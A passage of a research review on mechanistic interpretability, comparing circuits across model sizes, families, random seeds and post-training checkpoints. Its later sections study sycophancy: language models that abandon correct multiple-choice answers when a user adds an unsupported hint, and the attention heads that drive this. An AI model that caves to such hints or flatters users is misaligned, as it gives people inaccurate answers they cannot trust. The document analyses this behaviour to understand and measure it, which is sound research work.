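A head can therefore lose its old attention pattern and still matter for the same task. Only OLMoE had heads that changed this way, and Xu studied a single training run of each model, so it isn't clear how common this is. Head 4.6 in Pythia-160M may have left the IOI circuit, or it may have changed function within it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that many function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, began as induction heads, and that no heads changed in the other direction.

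### From smaller to larger models

Researchers mostly study small models because circuit searches take a lot of resources, so it matters whether the results hold for larger ones. In an early test, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) analysed how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes the outcome as mixed, because the standard techniques worked at that size but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found were doing. The study also didn't show that a circuit found in a small model would appear in a large one.

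In the Pythia family, Tigges and colleagues found that the same types of head appeared after similar amounts of training, whatever the model's size. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the models learned IOI. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any faster. The 6.9B and 12B models learned IOI about as fast as the 160M model, and more slowly than the sizes in between.

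Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found that heads that attend to the previous token emerged at similar times in Pythia models from 14M to 410M parameters, after around 2 billion training tokens. They emerged somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger models, and their position in the network was less consistent than their timing. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't establish what they contribute to the output.

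The models may share this timing because they trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and those skills were useful equally often in every Pythia model's training data. Xu's results don't show whether other model families follow the same schedule, because the checkpoints are too far apart. For example, OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, when its induction heads have already formed.

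Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of nodes was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the Greater-Than correlation is significant. The averages also include early checkpoints, where the models can't yet do the task and, as Tigges and colleagues note, the circuits generally mean little. Tigges and colleagues suggest that larger models spread each role over more heads, which would make it harder to disable a behaviour by removing a few heads than it is in a small model.

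The same type of head may affect a task differently in different models. Copy-suppression heads reduce GPT-2 small's preference for the right name on IOI, but in Pythia they increase that preference because they mostly suppress the wrong name.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested more directly whether a small model's circuit helps to find a large one's. They started from a list of importance scores, s_S, for the small model's heads and MLP blocks, and predicted the large model's scores as

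ŝ_L = s_S W,

where W is a matrix that says how much each component of the small model counts towards each component of the large one. To learn W, they ran the large model with each component's activation set somewhere between its clean and its corrupted value, closer to clean the higher its predicted score. They adjusted W until the output matched that of the unaltered model, with a penalty for keeping too many components. The method thus avoids a circuit search in the large model but still needs many experiments on it.

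They evaluated a circuit by its average faithfulness over a range of sizes. The table gives their results on multiple-choice questions for the best of several methods of choosing the training tasks. The last column shows the predicted circuit's gain over a random mapping, as a share of the gain from searching the large model directly.

| Models | Random mapping | Predicted circuit | Direct search | Share of the gain |
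|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | about 100% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report higher recovery, 50% for Llama 1B to 8B and 28–33% for Qwen, because they divide the predicted circuit's score by that of the directly found circuit without subtracting the score of a random mapping. By either calculation, the only pair with full recovery is Llama 1B to 3B, where the direct search did poorly, so the prediction only had to match a low score. On IOI for that pair, the direct circuit scored 0.28 and the best prediction 0.35, neither far above the 0.25 from a random mapping.

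The learned mapping does carry some information from the small model to the larger one. When Shao and colleagues shuffled the small model's scores or the columns of W, performance usually dropped most of the way to the random level. They also tried matching each layer to the layers at the same relative depth in the larger model, with no learning. This did no better than the random mapping on any of the six tasks, so a component's relative depth in a small model is not enough to locate its counterpart in a large one.

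### Other model families

Venkatesh disabled attention heads in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, starting with the most important, until a task was 80% impaired. The number of heads this took depended more on model family than on size. For IOI, it took five, two and three heads in the 160M, 1.4B and 6.9B Pythia models, and one head in each of three Qwen models from 0.5B to 7B. For continuing repeated sequences, it took 22 and 28 heads in the two larger Pythia models but only two to six in the Qwen models.

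Venkatesh attributes the contrast to Qwen's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their parameters. The two families also differ in their training data and tokenizers, and Venkatesh concedes that the comparison can't separate these causes. It is also doubtful that the single Qwen heads are circuits for IOI. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the most important head was in the first layer both for IOI and for recalling facts, and disabling a head there could disrupt almost any task. Venkatesh's control disabled a random head in a middle layer, which doesn't rule this out. Some of the Pythia results are also puzzling. The 160M model failed to continue repeated sequences, yet it was right more than 90% of the time in Makou and colleagues' copying task, which repeats a longer passage.

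Xu's *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) also points to differences between families. It compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on four tasks. In OLMoE, disabling the previous-token heads did more damage than disabling any other group on all the tasks except IOI. Xu proposes that this dependence comes from the mixture-of-experts design, but this remains a hypothesis because only one of the models has that design.

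The best evidence for a shared mechanism across families comes from *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026), which looked for the few directions in a model's activations that a task depends on, rather than comparing heads. It studied six models ranging from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 32B, including Llama and Gemma models. For IOI, Schiffman extracted these directions at the second mention of the repeated name and at the end of the prompt. Each model had between 16 and 143 of them in total, less than 5% of the available dimensions. Reversing the activations along these directions at either place made the models choose the wrong name almost every time, and removing the directions at both places brought performance close to chance.

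Schiffman then fitted a linear map from the activations at the repeated name to those at the end of the prompt. When Schiffman swapped the repeated name's activations, a model's own map explained 77% of the change at the end of the prompt. A map fitted on another model explained 60% on average after a translation between the two models' activations, and none of the change when the translation was scrambled.

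Part of this agreement follows from the task. The paired prompts differ only in which name is repeated, so every model that solves them has to carry that information from the repeated name to the end. But the task doesn't require a borrowed map to work, because two models could carry the same information in ways that no simple translation would match. Schiffman's result is therefore evidence that the models share a computation, at least for this step of IOI. It doesn't identify the heads that perform the step, so an engineer who wanted to disable them in a new model would still have to search for them.

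## Models trained separately from different random starts

Schiffman's results suggest that different model families share a step of the IOI computation, but not that they use similar parts for it. Model families differ in design and training data. Researchers can remove those differences by training one design several times on the same data and changing only the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting weights.

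The universality hypothesis holds that models trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, where a feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally. Olah and colleagues supported it in 2020 with evidence from image models. Many of these models had curve detectors in their early layers, and similar circuits computed them. In a passage Trott quotes, Olah and colleagues wrote that researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features and look for the same ones in every model if the strongest version of the hypothesis were true. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

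### Networks that combine permutations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested the hypothesis on a task whose candidate features are all known from mathematics. The task is to combine two elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements and, for each element, an inverse that undoes it. The main example is S₅, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. A small network with one hidden layer receives two reorderings, a and b, and must output the single reordering, ab, that has the same effect as doing both.

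A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Every finite group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, which are the building blocks of all the others. Chughtai and colleagues propose that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = tr( ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹) ) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹),

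where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the reordering that changes nothing. Its matrix is the identity, which has the largest possible trace, so the right answer gets the top score. A network can add up the scores from several representations.

In the network they studied most closely, the scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits cut the loss by 70%. They examined networks for seven groups, in two architectures with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm.

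But the networks didn't all use the same representations. Across 50 seeds on S₅, most learned the one-dimensional "sign" representation, which records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and many learned the four-dimensional "standard" one. Other representations appeared less often, and networks also varied in how many they learned.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that models share underlying principles but implement them in features and circuits that vary somewhat arbitrarily. They take their results as evidence for the weak version and against the strong one.

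### A dispute over the algorithm

That conclusion depends on having identified the right algorithm. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks with the same design on S₅ and explained the algorithm differently. They found that neurons respond to cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the set of reorderings that send a particular object to a particular place. Several neurons together check whether the answer belongs to such a set. Five objects and five places give 25 of these checks, which together identify any of the 120 reorderings without multiplying matrices.

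Stander and colleagues tested a prediction of this account. In a coset circuit, a neuron only needs to distinguish zero from any other input. The networks' usual activation function loses some of that information because it turns every negative input into zero. When the researchers replaced it with the absolute value, the networks had perfect accuracy and their loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They also argue that coset circuits would produce most of the evidence that Chughtai and colleagues offered.

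In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues partly reconcile the two accounts. In their description, representations do appear in the weights, but they act by permuting a small set of learned vectors. To test this, they wrote a program that uses the explanation to guarantee a network's minimum accuracy in a third of the time it takes to try every input. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their S₅ networks, while the two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. For the remaining networks, either the explanation is incomplete or the program's estimates are too cautious.

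The choice of representation may also be less arbitrary than it first appeared. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculated from the group alone, before any training, which parts of a network's embedding space could support a full solution. For S₅, this left two equally small candidates, and training favoured the same one with all 20 seeds. But eight of the 20 networks ended with only 33–58% of their embedding in that part of the space (measured by squared length), so they may still have differed in what else they learned. A small change at the start also reversed the preference. Random starts put about 13% of the embedding in each candidate, and when Jeong and colleagues raised the other candidate's share to 18%, training favoured it in all ten runs.

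### Clocks and pizzas

Addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2, is another group operation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this addition with 59 numbers instead of 12, and found two algorithms. In both, the network places each number t on a circle at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k.

In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two inputs, which requires it to multiply parts of one input by parts of the other. The logit for each possible answer c is

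clock(c) = cos( w(a + b − c) ).

In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the answer depends on which pair of opposite "slices" the midpoint falls in. The logit is

pizza(c) = |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| · cos( w(a + b − c) ).

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k. One pizza network was 32.8% accurate using one of its circles and 91.4% accurate using three.

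Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart by checking whether the right answer's logit depended on a − b. They then varied how much each network used learned rather than uniform attention weights. Networks with more learned attention tended to learn the clock algorithm and those with less tended to learn the pizza algorithm, with a sharp transition between them. Some networks may have combined the two. Many fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, had the circular embeddings that both algorithms need. Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of these other solutions.

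*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm. In both, a neuron responds when the answer is among a set of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Each circle arranges the numbers in a different order, so combining several circles singles out the right answer. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, under which the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together identify any whole number from 0 to 90.

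Whether these networks are evidence for universality therefore depends partly on how abstractly one describes them. McCracken and colleagues' description covers both kinds, and it may be specific enough for a scientist. But someone who found the multiplication step in a clock network and planned to disable it in other networks would not find it in a pizza network, even though both give the same answers.

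### Measuring the stability of attention heads

These are tiny networks that each do one task. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models instead. They used 12 designs, covering every combination of two, four or eight layers, eight or 16 heads per layer, and MLP blocks or none. They trained each design with two methods, using 50 random starts per method. They also trained GPT-2 small with both methods, using five random starts per method, which brought the total to 26 configurations and 1,210 models.

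To match heads between models, the researchers compared attention patterns. For a given prompt, a head's pattern is a table of how much attention each token pays to itself and to every earlier token. The stability score for a head i in one model, m, takes four steps:

1. Take another model n and a head j in the same layer. For each prompt p, treat the two heads' attention patterns, A_i(p) and A_j(p), as long lists of numbers and compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional.
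2. Average this similarity over all the prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in that layer of model n, and keep the highest average.
4. Average the result over all the other models.

As a formula, with N models in total,

S_i = 1/(N − 1) · Σ_{n≠m} max_j [ average over p of cos( A_i(p), A_j(p) ) ].

Bali and colleagues used 100 varied prompts, including stories, dialogues and snippets of code. In their main example, an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the end. In the eight- and 12-layer models generally, the least stable layer was near the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger than in shallower models. Letting a head match heads in any layer of the other model raised the scores only slightly, so the dip isn't just because the same heads form in different layers.

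A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret because unrelated heads have no fixed baseline score. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity, and two heads that both attend mostly to the first token will score highly whatever else they do. Several heads in one model can also share the same best match in another. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the same layer resemble each other more in early and late layers than in middle layers. Part of the dip in the middle layers may therefore arise because distinctive heads are harder to match, rather than because training is less consistent there. Comparing each head's best-match score with its similarity to an average head in the other model would help separate these explanations.

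Stability also fell sharply with prompt length when the researchers cut the same 20 prompts to between 5 and 50 words. Some of this drop comes from the measure itself. The first token can only attend to itself, so part of every pattern matches automatically, and that part counts for more in a short prompt. But most practical prompts are much longer than 50 words, so scores from short test prompts may overstate how similar the heads would be in use.

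### Weight decay, the residual stream and important heads

The two training methods were Adam, a standard optimiser, and AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay). AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the eight- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the models without them, but had little effect on stability in shallow models with MLP blocks. Models trained with the two methods predicted text about equally well.

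Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights cause some of the instability. In all 18 configurations with more than two layers, layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. (They also report correlations for two-layer models, but a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.) Weight decay penalizes large weights, but it doesn't guarantee identical features. Chughtai and colleagues used it in their main experiments, and their networks still learned different representations.

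The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues compared it between models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same pairs of prompts have similar activations in both models. CKA ignores rotations of the activations, so two models can score as similar even if they store the same information in different directions. The result fits Schiffman's finding that models can share a computation when their heads don't correspond. But CKA between activations and cosine similarity between attention patterns are different measures, so a higher score on one doesn't by itself show greater stability.

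They also switched off each head in turn and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Within each layer, they correlated this change with the heads' stability. The correlations became more negative in deeper layers, so the deeper the layer, the more its unstable heads tended to matter relative to its other heads. If this is right, some of the heads most worth explaining are among the hardest to find again in a retrained model.

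The evidence for this is weak, however. Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. With only eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. Switching off one head at a time also underestimates the importance of any head that has a backup.

### From attention patterns to circuits

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information but not what the head does with it. In GPT-2 small, for example, name-mover heads and negative name-mover heads both attend to names but have opposite effects on the answer. A score based on attention patterns could match one kind with the other. It could also miss a correspondence if two heads share a role in one model and a single head performs it in another.

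The score also depends on the choice of prompts. A name-mover head's characteristic behavior is copying names, but Bali and colleagues' general prompts may include few sentences with names to copy. On the other prompts, the score mostly reflects how heads behave outside the IOI task. It could therefore be low for two models with equivalent IOI circuits, or high for two models with different ones.

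Bali and colleagues didn't search for circuits in any of their models, so their results are evidence about one component of circuits, not about whether whole circuits recur across models. The results do give good reason not to assume that a head found in the middle of one model has a close counterpart in another. A direct test would find the IOI circuit in each retrained GPT-2 small and check every head's role with path patching, as Tigges and colleagues did across checkpoints. It would also need repeated searches within a single model as a baseline.

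### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott proposes five axes along which circuits in different models might correspond. The table applies them to induction heads.

| Axis | Two circuits correspond if they... | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | Good: heads that meet the functional definition appear in models of many sizes |
| Developmental | form at a similar point in training | Good: they follow similar courses during training |
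| Positional | occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth | Moderate: they tend to form at similar relative depths |
| Relational | interact with other components in the same way | Good, but partly by definition: they rely on previous-token heads |
| Configurational | occupy corresponding regions of the space of possible weights | Apparently untested |

Trott thinks two circuits need to match only on the functional axis to count as doing the same thing. Agreement on the other axes makes that claim more convincing and can help explain why models differ. Trott reports in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* not knowing of any study of induction heads on the configurational axis.

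Trott's own experiment used previous-token heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. Throughout each model's training, Trott tracked the strongest attention from any head to the preceding token. The resulting curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. This supports the developmental axis, although any two curves that start low and rise to a high plateau will be strongly correlated. The heads' position varied more, even between seeds of the same size. In the 14M model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed.

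Bali and colleagues' results add some support for the positional axis, at least for attention patterns. A head's best match in another model was usually in the same layer, though for heads in the middle layers it was more often in a neighbouring one. Researchers looking for a known type of head in a retrained model could therefore start near the layer where it appeared in the original model.

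## A circuit for following misleading hints, before and after post-training

A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so the two are more likely to share a circuit than models trained from different random starts, which often have different components. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested this on a circuit that matters for safety, the attention heads that make a model give up a right answer when the prompt contains a misleading hint. They followed the circuit through the public checkpoints of two post-training pipelines, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, and compared four other model families.

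### Caving and susceptibility

The models answered each multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a wrong option but gave no real evidence for it. In the simplest case, the user added "I think the answer is B". The other hints were an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example that showed the same question with a wrong answer.

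A model caves on a question if it answers correctly without the hint but switches to the hinted option with it. The caving rate is the share of such switches among the questions that the model gets right without the hint. Post-trained models caved at rates from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the hint. A second measure also captures shifts that are too small to change the answer:

susceptibility = p(X | prompt with hint) − p(X | prompt without hint),

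where X is the hinted option. If a hint raises the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.35, the susceptibility is 0.25, even if the model still answers C.

Gupta and colleagues sort the important heads by where they attend from the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. A reader head most often attends to the letter of the hinted option. A writer head usually attends to something else, but patching it reverses many switches.

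There is little evidence that readers pick up the hint and writers then turn it into an answer, as their names suggest. Gupta and colleagues tested this only in Gemma-2-2B. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only one when they held the writers' output fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed ten switches, but only three with the writers fixed, so the writers also pass on the effects of other heads. The hinted letter also appears in the list of options, so a head that attends to it may be responding to the answer the model is about to choose rather than to the hint.

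### Eight heads for four kinds of hint

To find the circuit, Gupta and colleagues patched the heads in the middle layers one at a time, using activations from the prompt without the hint, and ranked them by how many switches each patch reversed. They then patched the top eight together on held-out switches from all four kinds of hint. This reversed 92% of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure may be slightly too high, because a fifth of the test switches were also used to select the heads.

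Gupta and colleagues tested whether different kinds of hint rely on the same heads, since eight heads could also cover four kinds of hint if each kind used its own two. They selected heads using three kinds of hint and tested them on the fourth. These heads reversed 81–98% of the switches in Llama and 60–75% in Gemma-2-9B, so the different kinds of hint share most of the circuit.

The effect is spread across more heads in Qwen2.5-14B, where the top eight reversed only 44% of the switches and the top 16 reversed 58%. Even in the models with a compact circuit, single heads are rarely essential. In four of five models, ablating the most important head lowered caving by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head. GPT-2's name-mover heads were similarly dispensable because other heads could replace them.

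In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) offer an account of what the main writer does. They studied longer persuasive passages and found a few "decision heads" that copy whichever option they attend to. The strongest in Llama-3-8B is head 17.24, which has the same layer and head number as the main writer in Llama-3.1-8B. When they restored only this head's attention pattern to what it was without the persuasion, the probability of the right answer rose by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 when they restored the head's whole output. On this account, a misleading text mostly changes where the head attends.

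### Why testing base models in chat format misleads

One way to test whether post-training created the circuit is to give the base model the same prompts. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had done this a few months earlier with five pairs of models in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. The Llama-3.1-8B base model caved 11 times and its post-trained version about 5,950 times. In three other families, the base model caved at most 4% as often as the post-trained one, and only the Qwen base model caved more. They concluded that alignment tuning largely shapes this weakness.

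Both models in each pair had received the prompts in chat format, which uses speaker markers that most base models can't handle. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, four of six base models answered only 11–16% of the questions correctly in chat format, even without a hint. A model can't cave on a question that it already gets wrong, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison in plain text, which both versions of a model can handle. The table shows caving rates on questions that both versions answered correctly without the hint.

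| Model | Chat format: base | Chat format: post-trained | Plain text: base | Plain text: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 37% | 71% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19% | 77% | 33% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 15% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20% | 15% | 25% | 8% |

In chat format, post-training seems to increase caving in the first four models. In plain text, only OLMo 2 still shows an increase, and the increase isn't significant when the researchers score the models' written answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters. Post-training significantly reduces caving in Gemma-2-9B, Llama and both Qwen models.

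Low accuracy doesn't fully explain the zeros in chat format, since the table includes only questions that the base model got right. Llama's zero is based on 40 such questions. A base model that barely processes a chat prompt may ignore both the question and the hint but still get some answers right by luck.

Plain text isn't a neutral test either, because people normally use post-trained models in chat format, but it keeps the format fixed while the weights change. The earlier comparison did too, but in a format that only the post-trained models could handle, so failure to read the prompt looked like resistance to the hint.

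### Copying weights between checkpoints

The plain-text results show that base models cave. To test whether they use the same heads to do so, Gupta and colleagues copied the query and output weights of three readers and three writers from the Llama base model into the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint trained from it. A head's query weights help determine where it attends, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. If fine-tuning had built hint-following into these weights, the copy should have reduced caving. Caving was 80% before the copy and 81–82% after it. In Gemma-2-2B, it fell only from 100% to 95–99%.

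This null result shows only that the difference between the two models doesn't lie in these particular weights, because the copied heads still received their input from the post-trained model's other layers. A single head's weights could matter much more during pretraining, as Dahiya and Blondin's transplants into early Pythia models showed.

Gupta and colleagues also checked that copying weights can change caving at all. They copied the first 12 layers of the SFT checkpoint into the base model and tested this hybrid in chat format. Caving rose from 21% to 90%, and accuracy without hints rose from 3% to 72%. This is arguably better evidence for an inherited circuit than the main test, because the hybrid caved more often than the SFT checkpoint even though all six readers and writers, which are in layers 15 to 20, still had their base weights. But the researchers didn't patch those heads in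 the hybrid, so other parts of the base model could have produced the caving.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, provide independent evidence from Llama-3.1-8B. They found early heads that carry a user's stated opinion and later heads that retrieve the answer. They ranked the heads separately in the base and post-trained models. Seven of the top ten opinion heads and nine of the top ten retrieval heads were the same in both, whereas two random sets of ten heads would usually share none.

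The retrieval heads had almost the same effect in both models, but the effect of the strongest opinion heads more than doubled after post-training, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 restores the original answer. Some of this increase could come from the format, because Chen and colleagues tested the base model in plain text and the post-trained one in chat format, though they worded the opinion the same way in both.

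### A little assistant tuning is enough

If the base model already has the heads, something must make it use them in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without any misleading hints. They then measured how often it chose the hinted option on questions where Llama's official chat model follows the hint, including questions the fine-tuned model could not otherwise answer correctly. The rate was 86–94%, depending on the training examples, compared with 80% for the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code raised the rate to 81–91%.

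These rates overstate the loss of correct answers, because the briefly tuned models answered only 48–54% of the questions correctly without a hint, compared with 73% for the SFT checkpoint. But on questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, tuning on 200 examples raised susceptibility from 0.06 to 0.47, matching the SFT checkpoint. The eight heads from Llama's official chat model also accounted for much of the new hint-following. Patching them reversed 54–73% of the switches in the models tuned on assistant examples and 37–58% in those tuned on code.

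The base model can also start to cave without any further training. Gupta and colleagues put eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question, which raised susceptibility from 0.06 to 0.14. With the user and assistant markers removed, the same text gave a susceptibility of 0.04. On 41 items that the model answered correctly with either version, it caved on 19 after the marked dialogue and on none after the unmarked text. These items came from only 11 questions, so the effective sample is smaller than 41.

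This experiment gives the most direct evidence that the circuit predates post-training, because the model has only base weights. Patching three readers and three writers reversed 53% of the switches caused by the dialogue. Patching the writers alone reversed 48%, and patching the readers alone reversed only 2%, so the evidence that the circuit is inherited applies mainly to the writers.

In both experiments, the model also became better at answering questions without hints. For example, the dialogue raised its accuracy from 3% to 25%. Assistant tuning may therefore teach the model to answer in chat format, rather than separately teaching it to follow hints. The model was already sensitive to hints in plain text, and this sensitivity may carry over once it can answer in chat format.

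### The final reinforcement learning stage

Tülu 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR rewards an answer only if a check confirms that it is correct, as in mathematics or tasks with precise instructions (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, *Tülu 3*, 2024). This reward doesn't target hints, but Gupta and colleagues found that susceptibility rose between the DPO checkpoint and the final one in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests.

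The increases ranged from 0.009 to 0.116, with Tülu 3 8B and OLMo-2-7B at about 0.075 on the main set of graded hints. The models didn't become reliably less confident without a hint, so growing uncertainty doesn't seem to explain the increases.

The 13 comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from five pairs of checkpoints in two pipelines. The exception was Tülu 3 70B, where susceptibility changed by −0.001. RLVR had changed that model's weights 45 times less than the 8B model's, so the result is weak evidence about whether larger models resist the effect.

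Other measures of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, show a weaker pattern. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) scored checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 on three benchmarks. Scores rose from the preference stage to the final model in five of six cases, but only two increases, both in OLMo 3, exceeded two percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT, when every score was at least 85% of its final value.

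Susceptibility to misleading hints also depends on the post-training recipe. Meta's chat model starts from the same Llama base as Tülu 3 8B, but its susceptibility is 0.15–0.16 lower than the final Tülu model's. That gap is about twice the increase that Gupta and colleagues found in Tülu's RL stage. Preference training can also strengthen sycophancy with data that have nothing to do with agreeing with users. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a model can acquire sycophancy from the pair of models that generated such data.

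### Swapping attention patterns

To find out how the RL stage strengthens the hint, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the DPO and final checkpoints. They ran both on the same prompt and recorded where every head attended. They then ran one checkpoint again with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the lowest reader head. All other computation used the checkpoint's own weights. The result is the share of the difference that the swap moves:

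M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_donor − S_own),

where S is susceptibility and the donor is the checkpoint that supplies the patterns. Suppose the DPO checkpoint has a susceptibility of 0.30 and the final one 0.36. If the DPO checkpoint reaches 0.342 with the final checkpoint's attention, M is 0.7.

The table shows M for hints in the form of a suggested answer. The first number in each cell is for the final checkpoint with DPO attention, and the second is for the reverse swap.

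| Layers swapped | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Layer of the main writer head | 0.68, 0.64 | no separate writer layer |
| Middle layers and writer layer | 0.88, 0.89 | no separate writer layer |
| Three reader layers | −0.29, −0.27 | 0.53, 0.52 |
| 20 random sets of six other layers | all between −0.3 and 0.3 | all between −0.3 and 0.3 |

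Swapping the middle layers' attention patterns between the two checkpoints transfers most of the difference in hint-following in both directions and leaves correct answers to prompts without hints intact. The swap tests whether the difference passes through those attention patterns. It doesn't identify which weights the RL stage changed, because a head's attention also depends on everything computed in earlier layers. Copying weights from one checkpoint to the other tests whether the difference lies in those weights.

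In Tülu 3, the separate shares for the middle layers and the writer layer add up to far more than 1, but the share for swapping them together is only 0.88. This could be because they are two steps on one path, with the middle layers influencing where the writer layer attends. Sun and colleagues found such a path in their persuasion experiments, where changes in earlier layers lost most of their effect if the decision heads' attention stayed fixed. The reader layers fit this explanation less well, since swapping them in Tülu 3 moves susceptibility away from the donor's.

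One of the controls failed at first. Gupta and colleagues had required the middle layers to move more than twice as much as any control set without middle or reader layers. In Tülu 3, two random sets moved 0.63 to 0.74, and both contained the main writer's layer. The researchers then treated this layer as part of the circuit and drew the 20 new random sets without it. The correction is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results on the same questions, so the claim that only these layers matter needs a test on new questions. This rule is one of 13 they list that were set in advance and that their results did not meet.

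The samples are also small, with 57 questions for Tülu 3 and 54 for OLMo 2. On two kinds of hint not used before, the swap moved 0.48 to 0.78 of the difference in three of four cases. The fourth case had no clear difference to move.

### Outside multiple choice

The circuit matters much less when the model has to write an answer instead of choosing a letter. Gupta and colleagues tested this with open trivia questions in which the user states a wrong belief. In Gemma-2-2B, patching the circuit reversed 15.6% of the switches, while patching random heads reversed at most 7.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the circuit reversed 4 of 56 switches, one more than the best random set, although patching the writers alone reversed 10.

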